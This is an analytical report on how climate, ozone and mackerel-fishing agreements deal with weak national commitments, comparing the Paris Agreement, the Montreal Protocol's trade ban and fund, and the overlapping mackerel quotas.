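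### The International Court of Justice on weak pledges

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice rejected many governments' reading that the agreement leaves the content of an NDC entirely to the country that writes it. The UN General Assembly, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, had asked the Court for an advisory opinion on states' climate duties. The Court can give such an opinion without the consent of the states concerned, but the opinion does not bind them.

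The judges held unanimously that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary temperature goal and that countries have only limited discretion over their NDCs. Each country must do its utmost, under a stringent standard of due diligence, and the NDCs taken together must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. The standard is more demanding for countries with large past emissions and more resources.

This gives courts a standard to apply to a country that submits an NDC weaker than its last one, or that adopts no serious policies to achieve its NDC. It is less useful against a country whose pledge is merely too small, because the Court did not choose among the principles of fair shares or quantify any country's duty. If the NDCs together allow too much in total emissions, each government can agree that the total is too high and blame the others.

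The Court also held that customary international law requires every state to help prevent serious harm to the climate, so leaving the Paris Agreement does not end the duty. A non-party that does not cooperate with the parties bears the full burden of showing that its policies meet this duty. A state in breach may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay compensation. But someone would have to bring a case in a court with jurisdiction over that state, which usually requires the state's consent.

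### The emissions gap

Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with what the temperature goals require. Its report of 21 October 2026 concludes that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C by a significant margin. In UNEP's best case, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require cutting global emissions from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. If countries carried out their NDCs in full, emissions would fall by only 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

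UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries carry out their NDCs and keep up similar efforts afterwards. If they also kept their longer-term promises to reach net-zero emissions, warming would be about 2.1°C. The weakness of the NDCs is a larger problem than countries' failure to meet them, since full compliance would avoid only about 0.2°C of warming and still leave the world well above 2°C.

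The 2.6°C figure is higher than the 2.3 to 2.5°C in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). In Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, Anne Olhoff, who co-authored the 2026 report, attributed the increase to the US withdrawal and to upward revisions of past emissions. UNEP had estimated a year earlier that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C.

The US withdrawal also made the remaining countries' record look better. UNEP replaced the US pledge with current US policies in its calculations, so the global gap between national pledges and current policies narrowed without any country doing more. Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol had likewise made that treaty's compliance record look better.

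### Has the agreement lowered projected warming?

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to UNEP figures quoted in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Even the projection under current policies, 2.8°C, is lower. UNEP says the agreement played a large part in the improvement. Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* likewise argues that it pushed investment towards clean technology and led to national reforms that would probably not have happened otherwise. This is plausible, because a government that has to present a new target every five years must ask its ministries what they can deliver, and campaigners and courts can later hold it to that target.

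But nobody can observe how the same decade would have gone without the agreement. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper, partly because of subsidies that Germany, China and others had introduced before 2015, and countries would have bought many of them anyway. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies also fell from 3.1 to 2.8°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, but UNEP attributed some of that drop to changes in method rather than real progress.

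Climate Action Tracker found that most of the progress came before about 2020 and that the outlook has hardly changed since. This is also a problem for the agreement's defenders, because if repeated review made countries more ambitious, the later rounds of NDCs should have brought further improvement. Climate Action Tracker estimates that countries' targets would still leave emissions at 48 to 52 billion tonnes in 2035, while a path to 1.5°C would require 21 billion.

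A single year's emissions are even weaker evidence of the agreement's effect. The world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, but Infobae's *Las emisiones de CO2 de combustibles fósiles caerán un 0,4% en 2026* (2026) attributes part of that to an oil shortage caused by the conflict in Iran. The projected fall is 1.3 per cent in the United States, which has left the agreement, and 1.5 per cent in the EU, which includes some of the agreement's strongest supporters. CSIRO links the American figure mainly to coal use, which had jumped the year before because of cold weather and expensive gas. The agreement has probably lowered emissions somewhat, but these figures can't show by how much.

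### Experiments on pledges and shaming

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of review, though they are much simpler than diplomacy. Shortly before the Paris conference, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg designed a game in which players contributed poker chips to a common pot to prevent a "catastrophe". If the pot was large enough, everyone received a substantial payout, and if it fell short, they kept very little. The players knew only the range in which the necessary amount lay. They agreed on a collective target, announced individual pledges and then decided what to contribute.

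Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a game in which groups whose members reviewed each other's pledges set higher targets and promised more. However, most players gave less than they had promised and barely more than they would have without the review, and review did little to prevent the catastrophe in the game.

The uncertain threshold is an important part of the design because it weakens each player's incentive to contribute. Suppose ten players each stand to lose 15 euros, and the pot needs somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely, which is worth 0.15 euros to each player and 1.50 to the group. If a chip costs its owner 1 euro, the group gains from every contribution but the contributor loses. If everyone knew that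 the pot needed exactly 150 chips and it already held 149, any player would pay 1 euro to avoid losing 15. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups almost always cooperated when they knew the threshold, and that cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range. Climate negotiators agree on round numbers such as 1.5°C, but nobody knows exactly where the worst damage begins.

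The Paris Agreement relies partly on voters to punish governments that break their word, and laboratory games have no voters. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested this in survey experiments on national samples of Americans, published in 2022 as *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*. They varied how far the United States had complied with its Paris commitment and whether foreign countries criticised it, then measured support for complying. Foreign criticism increased support, more so when the country had done part of what it promised than when it had done nothing, and more among Democrats than Republicans. A government could weaken the effect by answering its critics. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries.

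Shaming therefore seems to work least well on a government that has rejected its commitments outright, particularly if its supporters agree with it. In an earlier study of 26 countries, Tingley and Tomz found that people were more willing to shame or sanction polluters that violated a treaty. This may be a disadvantage of the Paris design, since a country that misses its NDC may not have violated any obligation.

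Both methods have limits. Tingley and Tomz measured opinions, which may not influence governments, and Barrett and Dannenberg's players did not meet every year for decades, as countries do in climate talks. The political scientist Jessica Green doubts that free riding is the main obstacle. She told Inside Climate News that fossil fuel companies' influence on domestic politics is "the first order problem". If she is right, even a treaty with good incentives between countries could fail, because industries that lose from it would still influence the governments that sign it. Barrett would keep the Paris Agreement and add narrower agreements for particular industries or gases, with stronger incentives to take part.

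### Climate finance: a total without shares

Countries make their own emission pledges, but developed countries' promises of money to poorer ones are mostly collective. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and cope with climate change. They did not agree on how much each would provide.

By the OECD's count, climate finance from developed countries reached $83 billion in 2020 and did not pass their goal of $100 billion a year until 2022. Oxfam, which counted loans only for the benefit they gave the borrower, put the true value for 2020 at no more than $24.5 billion. Developed countries had missed their collective deadline, but no single government had broken a promise because the goal did not set national shares. Outside researchers had to calculate those. Carbon Brief calculated in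 2022 that the United States would owe about $40 billion a year if developed countries divided the goal by past emissions, and that it had given about $8 billion in 2020. The United States had never accepted that way of dividing the goal.

The successor goal, agreed at the Baku summit in 2024, is at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developed countries are to take the lead, but they again have no national shares, and the money can come from public or private sources.

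Countries have not even set a clear total for adaptation finance, which pays for protection against the effects of climate change. *COP30 wrap* (Hurley, Ainger et al., 2025) reports that countries at the 2025 summit in Belém called for tripling it by 2035. They did not say what amount they wanted to triple. Developed countries had earlier promised to double their 2019 level by 2025, to about $40 billion a year, and tripling that would mean about $120 billion. UNEP put the actual flow of public money in 2023 at $26 billion, which would make the target $78 billion. Until governments choose a baseline, no one can show that donors have fallen short, even collectively.

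### The collapse in Antalya

Governments had a chance to settle the baseline at COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. An early draft of the main agreement proposed at least $120 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, but later versions dropped the figure, as allAfrica reports. The final draft only included a request for options for a baseline by the following year. It also put developing countries' adaptation needs at about $305 billion a year, according to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine.

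The summit failed because of a dispute over fossil fuels. More than 130 countries wanted to repeat the call, made in Dubai in 2023, to move away from them. Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted, and the final draft referred to the Dubai outcome without mentioning fossil fuels. The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they normally decide by consensus, and a formal objection can block a decision. This usually helps the countries that want to do least, and here it had kept fossil fuels out of the draft. But the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others then used the same power to reject the draft.

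On 22 November, more than 44 hours after the scheduled close, the summit's president announced that there was no consensus. Hindustan Times reports that the previous summit to fail to adopt its main decision was the one in Copenhagen in 2009.

The dispute was also about fair shares. The draft acknowledged that past emissions had used most of the carbon budget for 1.5°C, but it did not name the countries responsible. India, speaking for a group of developing countries, asked, "Whose emissions?" The group had reservations about the text but was willing to keep negotiating. The EU objected instead that the text required too little of every country, and refused to endorse it.

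The Paris Agreement remains in force after the collapse, as do every country's NDC and its duty to submit the next one. Countries also adopted several narrower decisions, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* describes. They failed to extend a programme to encourage faster emission cuts, which Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's account in Down To Earth (2026). The goal of tripling adaptation finance, agreed in Belém, still stands but has no baseline. Governments will take up fossil fuels and finance again in Addis Ababa in 2027, a year before the second stocktake is due.

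## The Montreal Protocol: limits backed by trade restrictions and funding

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. It has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

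The best known of these substances are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. According to the OECD, scientists suggested in 1974 that CFCs might destroy ozone, and the United States banned them in non-essential aerosols in 1978. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the treaty in 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989.

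### The schedules

The original protocol required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989 and halve it by 1998. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. As governments learned more about the damage and the alternatives, they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, which developed countries had to finish by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* recalls that Mostafa Tolba, the UN environment chief who helped negotiate the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement.

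The parties can strengthen the protocol without negotiating a new treaty. A two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can tighten the schedule for a substance the treaty already covers, and the change then binds every party without ratification. In practice, the parties have made these decisions by consensus. Adding a new substance requires an amendment that countries must ratify.

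Each country's limit was a percentage of its own past consumption, so the shares followed existing use. Developing countries had a later deadline, which reflected past responsibility and ability to pay, but unlike under Kyoto, they also had binding limits. The principle used to divide the limits mattered less than it does for carbon dioxide, because every country eventually had to reach zero CFCs, apart from a few exempted uses. Countries could still argue about how quickly each should get there and who should pay.

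### The ban on trade with non-parties

Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties by 1990. The original 1987 text (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) banned only developing countries from exporting CFCs to non-parties, starting in 1993. Developed countries could continue, but those exports would count toward their own consumption limits. The treaty defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 would then be counted as consuming 70 tonnes if the buyer was a party, but 100 if it was not.

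The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, as amended, bans all parties from exporting controlled substances to non-parties. It also covers products that contain CFCs. The parties listed such products, including refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans, and banned imports of them from non-parties. They also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible.

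The ban exempts non-parties that meet the treaty's limits and submit data to prove it. A country that has joined the treaty but rejected the controls on a particular substance counts as a non-party for that substance, so the ban also pressures members to accept later amendments.

### The Multilateral Fund

Developing countries risked losing both supplies and customers under the trade ban, but the ban did not help them pay for new equipment. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Suppose a refrigerator factory must spend $2 million to switch to another coolant but will save $0.5 million on materials. The fund can pay the $1.5 million difference, but not the cost of expanding the factory.

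Developed countries pay into the fund roughly in proportion to their contributions to the UN budget, which depend mainly on national income. Seven developed and seven developing countries run it, and neither group can outvote the other. The fund has usually paid for national phase-outs in instalments, releasing each one after checks that the country had met its earlier targets. Governments acknowledged in the treaty that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money, so if donors stopped paying, developing countries would have an excuse to stop their phase-outs.

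India was planning to expand its CFC production when it first declined to join the Montreal Protocol. It joined in 1992, when it faced a shrinking export market and could expect payments for phasing out CFCs, according to Inside Climate News. Its decision is evidence that the combination of trade restrictions and funding worked, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

### The non-compliance procedure

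A party can bring a case about another party or report its own difficulties, and the treaty's secretariat can raise problems it finds in countries' data. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then looks for a solution, usually a plan with dates by which the country must return to its schedule. All the parties together make the final decision. They can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade controlled substances with other parties and its access to the fund.

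Suspending those rights would put a party in much the same position as a country that never joined. Unlike under Kyoto, a member facing punishment could not escape it by leaving, because it would then face the trade ban as an outsider.

### A tipping point in membership

Barrett set out the logic of the trade ban in a 2016 paper, which Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) summarises for students. In his model, the ban stops trade between members and non-members, so both lose the gains from it. As membership grows, a country therefore loses more by staying out and less by joining.

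The earlier ten-country example shows how this changes the decision. Cutting costs a country 2.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1. Suppose also that each trading partner a country loses costs it 0.4. If *n* of the other nine countries have joined:

- a country that joins gets (*n* + 1) − 2.5 − 0.4 × (9 − *n*), because it loses trade with those still outside;
- a country that stays out gets *n* − 0.4*n*, because it loses trade with the members.

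| Others that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

A country still does slightly better outside the treaty when six others are in it. Once seven others are in, it does better to join, and the advantage grows with each additional member. Even the last country would do better to free ride if there were no trade ban. Because of the ban it joins, which leaves no country outside for the ban to hurt.

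The tipping point depends on how much trade is at stake, and there would be none if losing each trading partner lowered a country's payoff by less than about 0.17. Even a country facing nine members would then prefer to stay out, because losing trade with all nine would lower its payoff by less than the 1.5 it gains by not cutting.

Even when a tipping point exists, countries may never reach it, because everyone joining and everyone staying out are both stable outcomes. If a country thinks each of the other nine has a 50% chance of joining, it expects to lose 1.5 by joining, so staying out looks safer even though all ten would be better off if they all joined. Economists call this a coordination problem. Each country wants to join if enough others do, but it is hard to make countries confident that the others will.

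Montreal's negotiators reduced that risk by having the treaty take effect only once 11 countries, together accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A country could then ratify early without fear of having to cut its consumption and trade almost alone. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret this threshold as a deliberate way of getting countries past the tipping point.

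They also compared two ways of linking trade to a public good in the laboratory. In one, a single player's vote imposed the link on everyone. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Players attempted the link more often in the first version, but in the second they coordinated successfully more often and groups earned more overall.

For evidence outside the laboratory, Barrett and Dannenberg cite Ulrich Wagner's work on when countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. They read it as showing that, because of the trade ban, early ratifications led other countries to ratify. In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), Wagner models each government as deciding in every period whether to join, with the net benefit of joining rising over time. His estimates therefore depend on how well the model separates the influence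 of other members from other things that made joining more attractive, such as new scientific evidence and cheaper substitutes.

### Why the threat was credible

If factories could move to non-parties and sell CFCs back to members, production would rise abroad as it fell at home, and the members' cuts would achieve less. Economists call this leakage. Banning the trade protected the cuts, which gave members a reason to keep the ban even though it also cost them money and outsiders might expect them to give it up.

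In the ten-country example, when nine countries have joined the treaty, each gains 9 from the members' cuts and loses 0.4 by banning trade with the one outsider. The ban leaves each member better off if leakage through the outsider would otherwise destroy more than about 4 per cent of that gain. When only three countries have joined, each gains 3 from the cuts and would lose 2.8 from a ban, so the ban is worthwhile only if leakage would otherwise destroy more than 93 per cent of the gain. The threat of a ban can therefore become believable once most countries have joined, even if it was not believable when there were few members.

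The ban was also practical for CFCs because customs officers could look for a short list of chemicals and the products that contained them. A similar measure for carbon dioxide would have to cover almost everything a country exports. Barrett pointed out in 2008 that two identical products from the same country could have very different carbon footprints, depending for instance on how their makers generated electricity. He also warned that trade restrictions strong enough to force countries into a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. Countries outside the treaty could also retaliate, and Barrett and Dannenberg show that linking trade to a public good is less likely to help when retaliation is possible.

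### Substitutes and the cost of acting

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several other reasons why ozone depletion was easier to address than its global scale suggests. The danger was easy to explain, because a thinner ozone layer meant more skin cancer. Scientists largely agreed on the cause, reasonable substitutes were available, and for most countries the estimated benefits of acting exceeded the costs.

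In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of well over $1 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. In terms of the ten-country example, the United States' own benefit from cutting exceeded its cost. It therefore had no reason to free ride, and its main worry was that leakage would undo its cuts.

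Industry also had reasons to accept controls. DuPont, the leading American manufacturer, no longer earned large profits from CFCs because its patents had expired, and it had researched replacements it could sell instead. Scholars who agree with Jessica Green that corporate power matters more than free riding think the ozone treaty succeeded because the chemical industry supported it.

Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the Environmental Protection Agency at the time, remembers the order of events differently. He told Inside Climate News that industry opposed the treaty until the signing and was "flabbergasted" when governments agreed. At an event on alternatives that he held in Montreal before the signing, companies had little to offer. After it, they looked again and found more substitutes than they had expected. Andersen has spent his career supporting the protocol, so he is hardly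 neutral, but the incentive he describes is real, because a company has little reason to reveal a substitute while it still hopes to defeat the rule that would require it.

### The former Soviet states

The first serious compliance problem came from the former Soviet bloc. The treaty classed most of these countries as developed, so they had to stop using new CFCs by 1996 and could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and two other countries told the parties that they would miss the deadline because their economies were collapsing.

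The parties treated this statement as a case under the non-compliance procedure. They supported foreign aid for the countries' phase-outs but made it depend on progress and proper reporting. They also restricted Russia's CFC exports to other former Soviet states, over its objections. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, provided much of the money, and several governments paid Russia to close its CFC factories. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

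Russia's noncompliance was a harder test than any Kyoto's enforcement branch faced, because a large producer was openly breaking its limit. But Russia lacked the money to stop making CFCs and was not determined to continue. It also wanted aid and continued trade. The case shows that conditional help can bring such a country back into compliance, but it is weaker evidence of what would work with a government that rejects the goal.

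### The unexpected CFC-11

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFCs for ordinary uses. CFC-11 continued to escape from old insulating foam, but those emissions should have declined slowly as the foam aged. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012.

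Researchers inferred the increase in CFC-11 emissions from measurements at remote stations, where the concentration of the gas was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. Changes in the movement of air could explain only part of the pattern, and the researchers concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

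The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China. It reported in 2018 that 18 companies had admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The following year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues published an analysis of measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which pick up air from eastern China. They found that eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Much of the world has no station close enough to trace emissions to a region, so the source of the rest of the rise remained uncertain.

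The Chinese government inspected foam and chemical companies, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible, although it disputed that the production it had uncovered could account for the whole rise. The other parties asked their scientific and technical experts to investigate but never suspended China's trading rights or formally found it in non-compliance. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level.

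The treaty's reporting system had missed the breach because it relied on governments' figures, which omit production that governments don't know about or want to hide. Scientists discovered it through independent air measurements about six years after it began. The quick fall in emissions afterwards suggests that exposure was enough in this case. China had agreed to the phase-out and had accepted $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC production, so the illegal plants broke China's own rules as well as the treaty's. The episode provides little evidence of what the parties would have done if the government had defended the plants.

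### Would countries have cut CFCs anyway?

If ozone was an easy case, countries might have phased out CFCs without a treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made the cuts of the late 1980s voluntarily. Many of those cuts came before the treaty required them, and richer countries made larger ones.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking further ahead. They used data from about 30 countries for 1976 to 1988 to estimate how CFC production changed as incomes rose. Production grew until a country's income reached about $16,000 per person (in 1986 prices), then declined. Most of the world was far below that level. They projected that production would triple over the next fifty years if this relationship held, but under the treaty it fell almost to zero.

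The projection probably overstates the treaty's effect. Most of the data came from before the discovery of the ozone hole, and governments that learned of it might have acted even without a treaty. Cheaper substitutes would also have spread to some poorer countries. The two findings are still compatible, because rich countries may have made their early cuts largely in their own interest, while the treaty did more to prevent growth in CFC use in countries that were only beginning to buy refrigerators. Swanson and Mason's estimate also implies that developing countries gave up the most future production, which is a strong argument for having the Multilateral Fund pay them.

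CFCs and related substances supported refrigeration, air conditioning and aerosol businesses worth more than 350 billion dollars in today's money in the United States alone, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*. Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change, but governments still had to regulate large industries, and they did so with binding limits.

### The Kigali Amendment

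Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but can warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016, the parties agreed to bring HFCs under the treaty. Their Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019 and could avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026).

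The amendment requires countries to reduce HFCs but not eliminate them, and again gives developing countries longer. India must freeze its production and consumption in 2028 and reach an 85 per cent cut in 2047. According to the industry page *Kigali Amendment*, the later group of developing countries, which includes India, calculates its starting point partly from HFC consumption in 2024 to 2026. A country that used more HFCs in those years, which came well after the agreement, gets a higher limit.

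As of October 2023, 155 parties had ratified, according to UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/25* (2023). By November 2026, the total was 176 of 198, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The 22 parties that had not ratified include Iran, Ukraine, Qatar and Kazakhstan. Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports that an Iranian official blamed Iran's delay on American and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure.

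In a Project Syndicate article, Barrett and his co-authors credit the Kigali Amendment's ban on trade with non-parties for making ratification attractive. The ban does not start until 2033. Countries may have joined in anticipation of it, but they also had other reasons. The Multilateral Fund requires developing countries to ratify, or formally promise to, before it supports their HFC cuts. In the United States, the chemical industry pressed for ratification, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 with votes from Democrats and Republicans.

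The Protocol's funding is now less certain than its membership. The treaty's technical panel estimated that the fund would need between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on 695 million dollars, of which only 360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years. The total is 28 per cent below the record 965 million for the previous three years and little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

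The HFC-23 emissions that countries report also do not match atmospheric measurements, according to KT Press. Factories release this potent greenhouse gas as a by-product of making another refrigerant. IISD reports that such discrepancies were among the more contentious issues at the parties' 2025 meeting. The gap was still unexplained when the parties met in Kigali a year later.

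## North-East Atlantic mackerel: national quotas that add up to too much

The size of each country's share matters more for mackerel than it did for CFCs, because countries want to keep catching mackerel, whereas they all had to give up CFCs in the end. The countries that fish for mackerel in the North-East Atlantic often agree on a total catch. But they have not agreed on a division that includes all of them, so they set national quotas that add up to more than the total.

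### Who decides what

Each September the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, estimates the size of the mackerel stock and recommends a maximum total catch for the following year. It does not recommend how to divide that catch among countries.

Six coastal states have mackerel in their waters: the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. They meet in London in the autumn to negotiate a total allowable catch (TAC) and each party's share of it. The EU then divides its quota among its member states by fixed percentages.

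Coastal states control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from their shores. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), a regional fisheries management organisation, sets the rules for the international waters beyond. Between 14 and 25 per cent of the mackerel catch came from these waters in 2018 to 2024. NEAFC's members are the EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, Russia, and Denmark on behalf of the Faroes and Greenland. Russia is not one of the six coastal states and has taken most of its mackerel in international waters.

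NEAFC can adopt a binding rule by a two-thirds majority, but any member can exempt itself by objecting within 50 days. The others then have another 40 days to object, and if three members object, the rule binds nobody. The majority can therefore act without waiting for the most reluctant member, but that member can carry on as before.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires countries that share a fish stock to "seek" agreement on how to conserve it. They must negotiate in good faith but do not have to reach an agreement. If the talks fail, each coastal state can set a catch limit for its own waters. It must still prevent overfishing there, but it can refuse to let an international court review the limit. A 1995 agreement that builds on the convention requires countries fishing in international waters to join the regional organisation or follow its rules. Neither treaty gives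 a court the power to divide the mackerel among countries that cannot agree.

### Past catches and moving fish

The old division of the stock between the EU, Norway and the Faroes relied heavily on past catches, in line with the principle of existing use.

A rival principle, zonal attachment, gives each country a share according to how much of the stock lives in its waters and for how long. Suppose 40 per cent of the stock is in a country's waters for three months and none for the other nine. The country's share is 10 per cent if negotiators average over the year, but 40 per cent if they count only those three months. The choice matters for mackerel because they spawn off western Europe in late winter and spring, then swim north to feed in summer. Iceland has argued that the fish put on much of their weight in its waters, eating food that other species there could have eaten.

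Countries can also claim a larger share because they depend on fishing. Fish products make up around nine tenths of the Faroes' goods exports, while mackerel is a tiny part of the EU's economy. But a Spanish or Irish fishing port may depend on mackerel just as heavily, which national figures don't show.

From about 2007, mackerel appeared in large numbers further north and west. Scientists have proposed several causes, including warmer water, a larger stock and the search for food. Catch data in ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) show that the northern area's share of the catch rose from 10 per cent in 2006 to 49 per cent in 2014 and 61 per cent in 2021, then fell to 39 per cent in 2024. This area includes the Norwegian Sea and the waters around Iceland, the Faroes and east Greenland. Catches show where boats fished, which is not quite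 the same as where the fish were.

Iceland caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 112,286 tonnes in 2008. The other coastal states had long refused to recognise it as a coastal state for mackerel, so it had no share to exceed. The Faroes had a share but decided it was out of date, and their catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 tonnes in 2011. The established countries did not reduce their own catches to make room.

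### Why a high quota can pay off

A country that sets itself a high quota gets more fish immediately, and the other countries bear most of the damage to the stock. A high quota can also improve the country's position in later negotiations.

Suppose a newcomer is offered 5 per cent of a total catch of 500,000 tonnes, which is 25,000 tonnes. It refuses, sets itself a quota of 80,000 tonnes and catches all of it. After a few years it has a catch record to support its claim, and the others can end the overfishing only by offering it more. If they settle on 12 per cent and the total is still 500,000 tonnes, the newcomer gets 60,000 tonnes a year. Even if overfishing has halved the total, it gets 30,000 tonnes, which is more than the original offer. It would be worse off than under that offer, in annual catch, only if the total fell below about 208,000 tonnes. A country that kept to its old share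 throughout would have its percentage cut to make room for the newcomer, and the stock would also be smaller.

The Faroes took about 2 per cent of the catch in 2009. In March 2014, after several years of high Faroese quotas, the EU and Norway agreed to give them 12.6 per cent. The same deal gave Norway 22.5 per cent and set aside 15.6 per cent for Iceland, Greenland and Russia, none of which had signed it. Those three countries took 26 per cent of the 2014 catch.

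Established parties also use this tactic. After the 2014 arrangement expired at the end of 2020, Norway increased its catch from 211,672 tonnes that year to 294,086 tonnes in 2022. It then made a deal with the UK and the Faroes in 2024, which Iceland joined in December 2025. The *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations between the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom* (2025), published by the UK government, gives Norway 28.24 per cent of the TAC. Norway, Iceland and the Faroes then transferred a combined 5.19 per cent to the UK under bilateral deals, which produced the final shares in the table. The catch figures come from ICES, and all quantities are in tonnes.

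| Country | Catch in 2005 | Highest catch since then | Final share of 2026 TAC | 2026 quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 363 | 172,960 (2014) | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| Faroe Islands | 9,769 | 175,832 (2023) | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Norway | 119,678 | 294,086 (2022) | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| UK | 152,714 | 287,866 (2014) | 30.55% | 91,348 |

All four quotas are far below the countries' highest catches, because the stock has shrunk. But Iceland and the Faroes still have much more than they caught in 2005, while Norway and the UK have less. The newcomers' gains do not all come from hard bargaining, since having more mackerel in their waters would have given them a good claim to a larger share under zonal attachment even if they had fished modestly. Their high quotas probably helped them get that share sooner, and they kept the extra fish they caught in the meantime.

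### The arithmetic for 2026

ICES advised a maximum catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70 per cent less than it had advised for 2025. It estimated the spawning stock (the weight of fish old enough to breed) at 2.74 million tonnes, below the limit of 3.07 million tonnes under which it expects the stock to reproduce poorly. The advised catch would give the stock an even chance of being back above that limit in 2027.

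The four parties instead chose a TAC of 299,010 tonnes, which ICES had listed as one of several alternative scenarios. The figure comes from a rule that lowers the fishing rate in proportion to the stock's size when the stock is below a healthier level of 4.12 million tonnes. ICES's normal target rate is 0.191, so with the stock at 2.74 million tonnes the rule gives 0.191 × 2.74 ÷ 4.12 = 0.127. On that basis, the Faroese government said that the TAC followed an ICES principle, a claim that WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* called "striking" given the actual advice.

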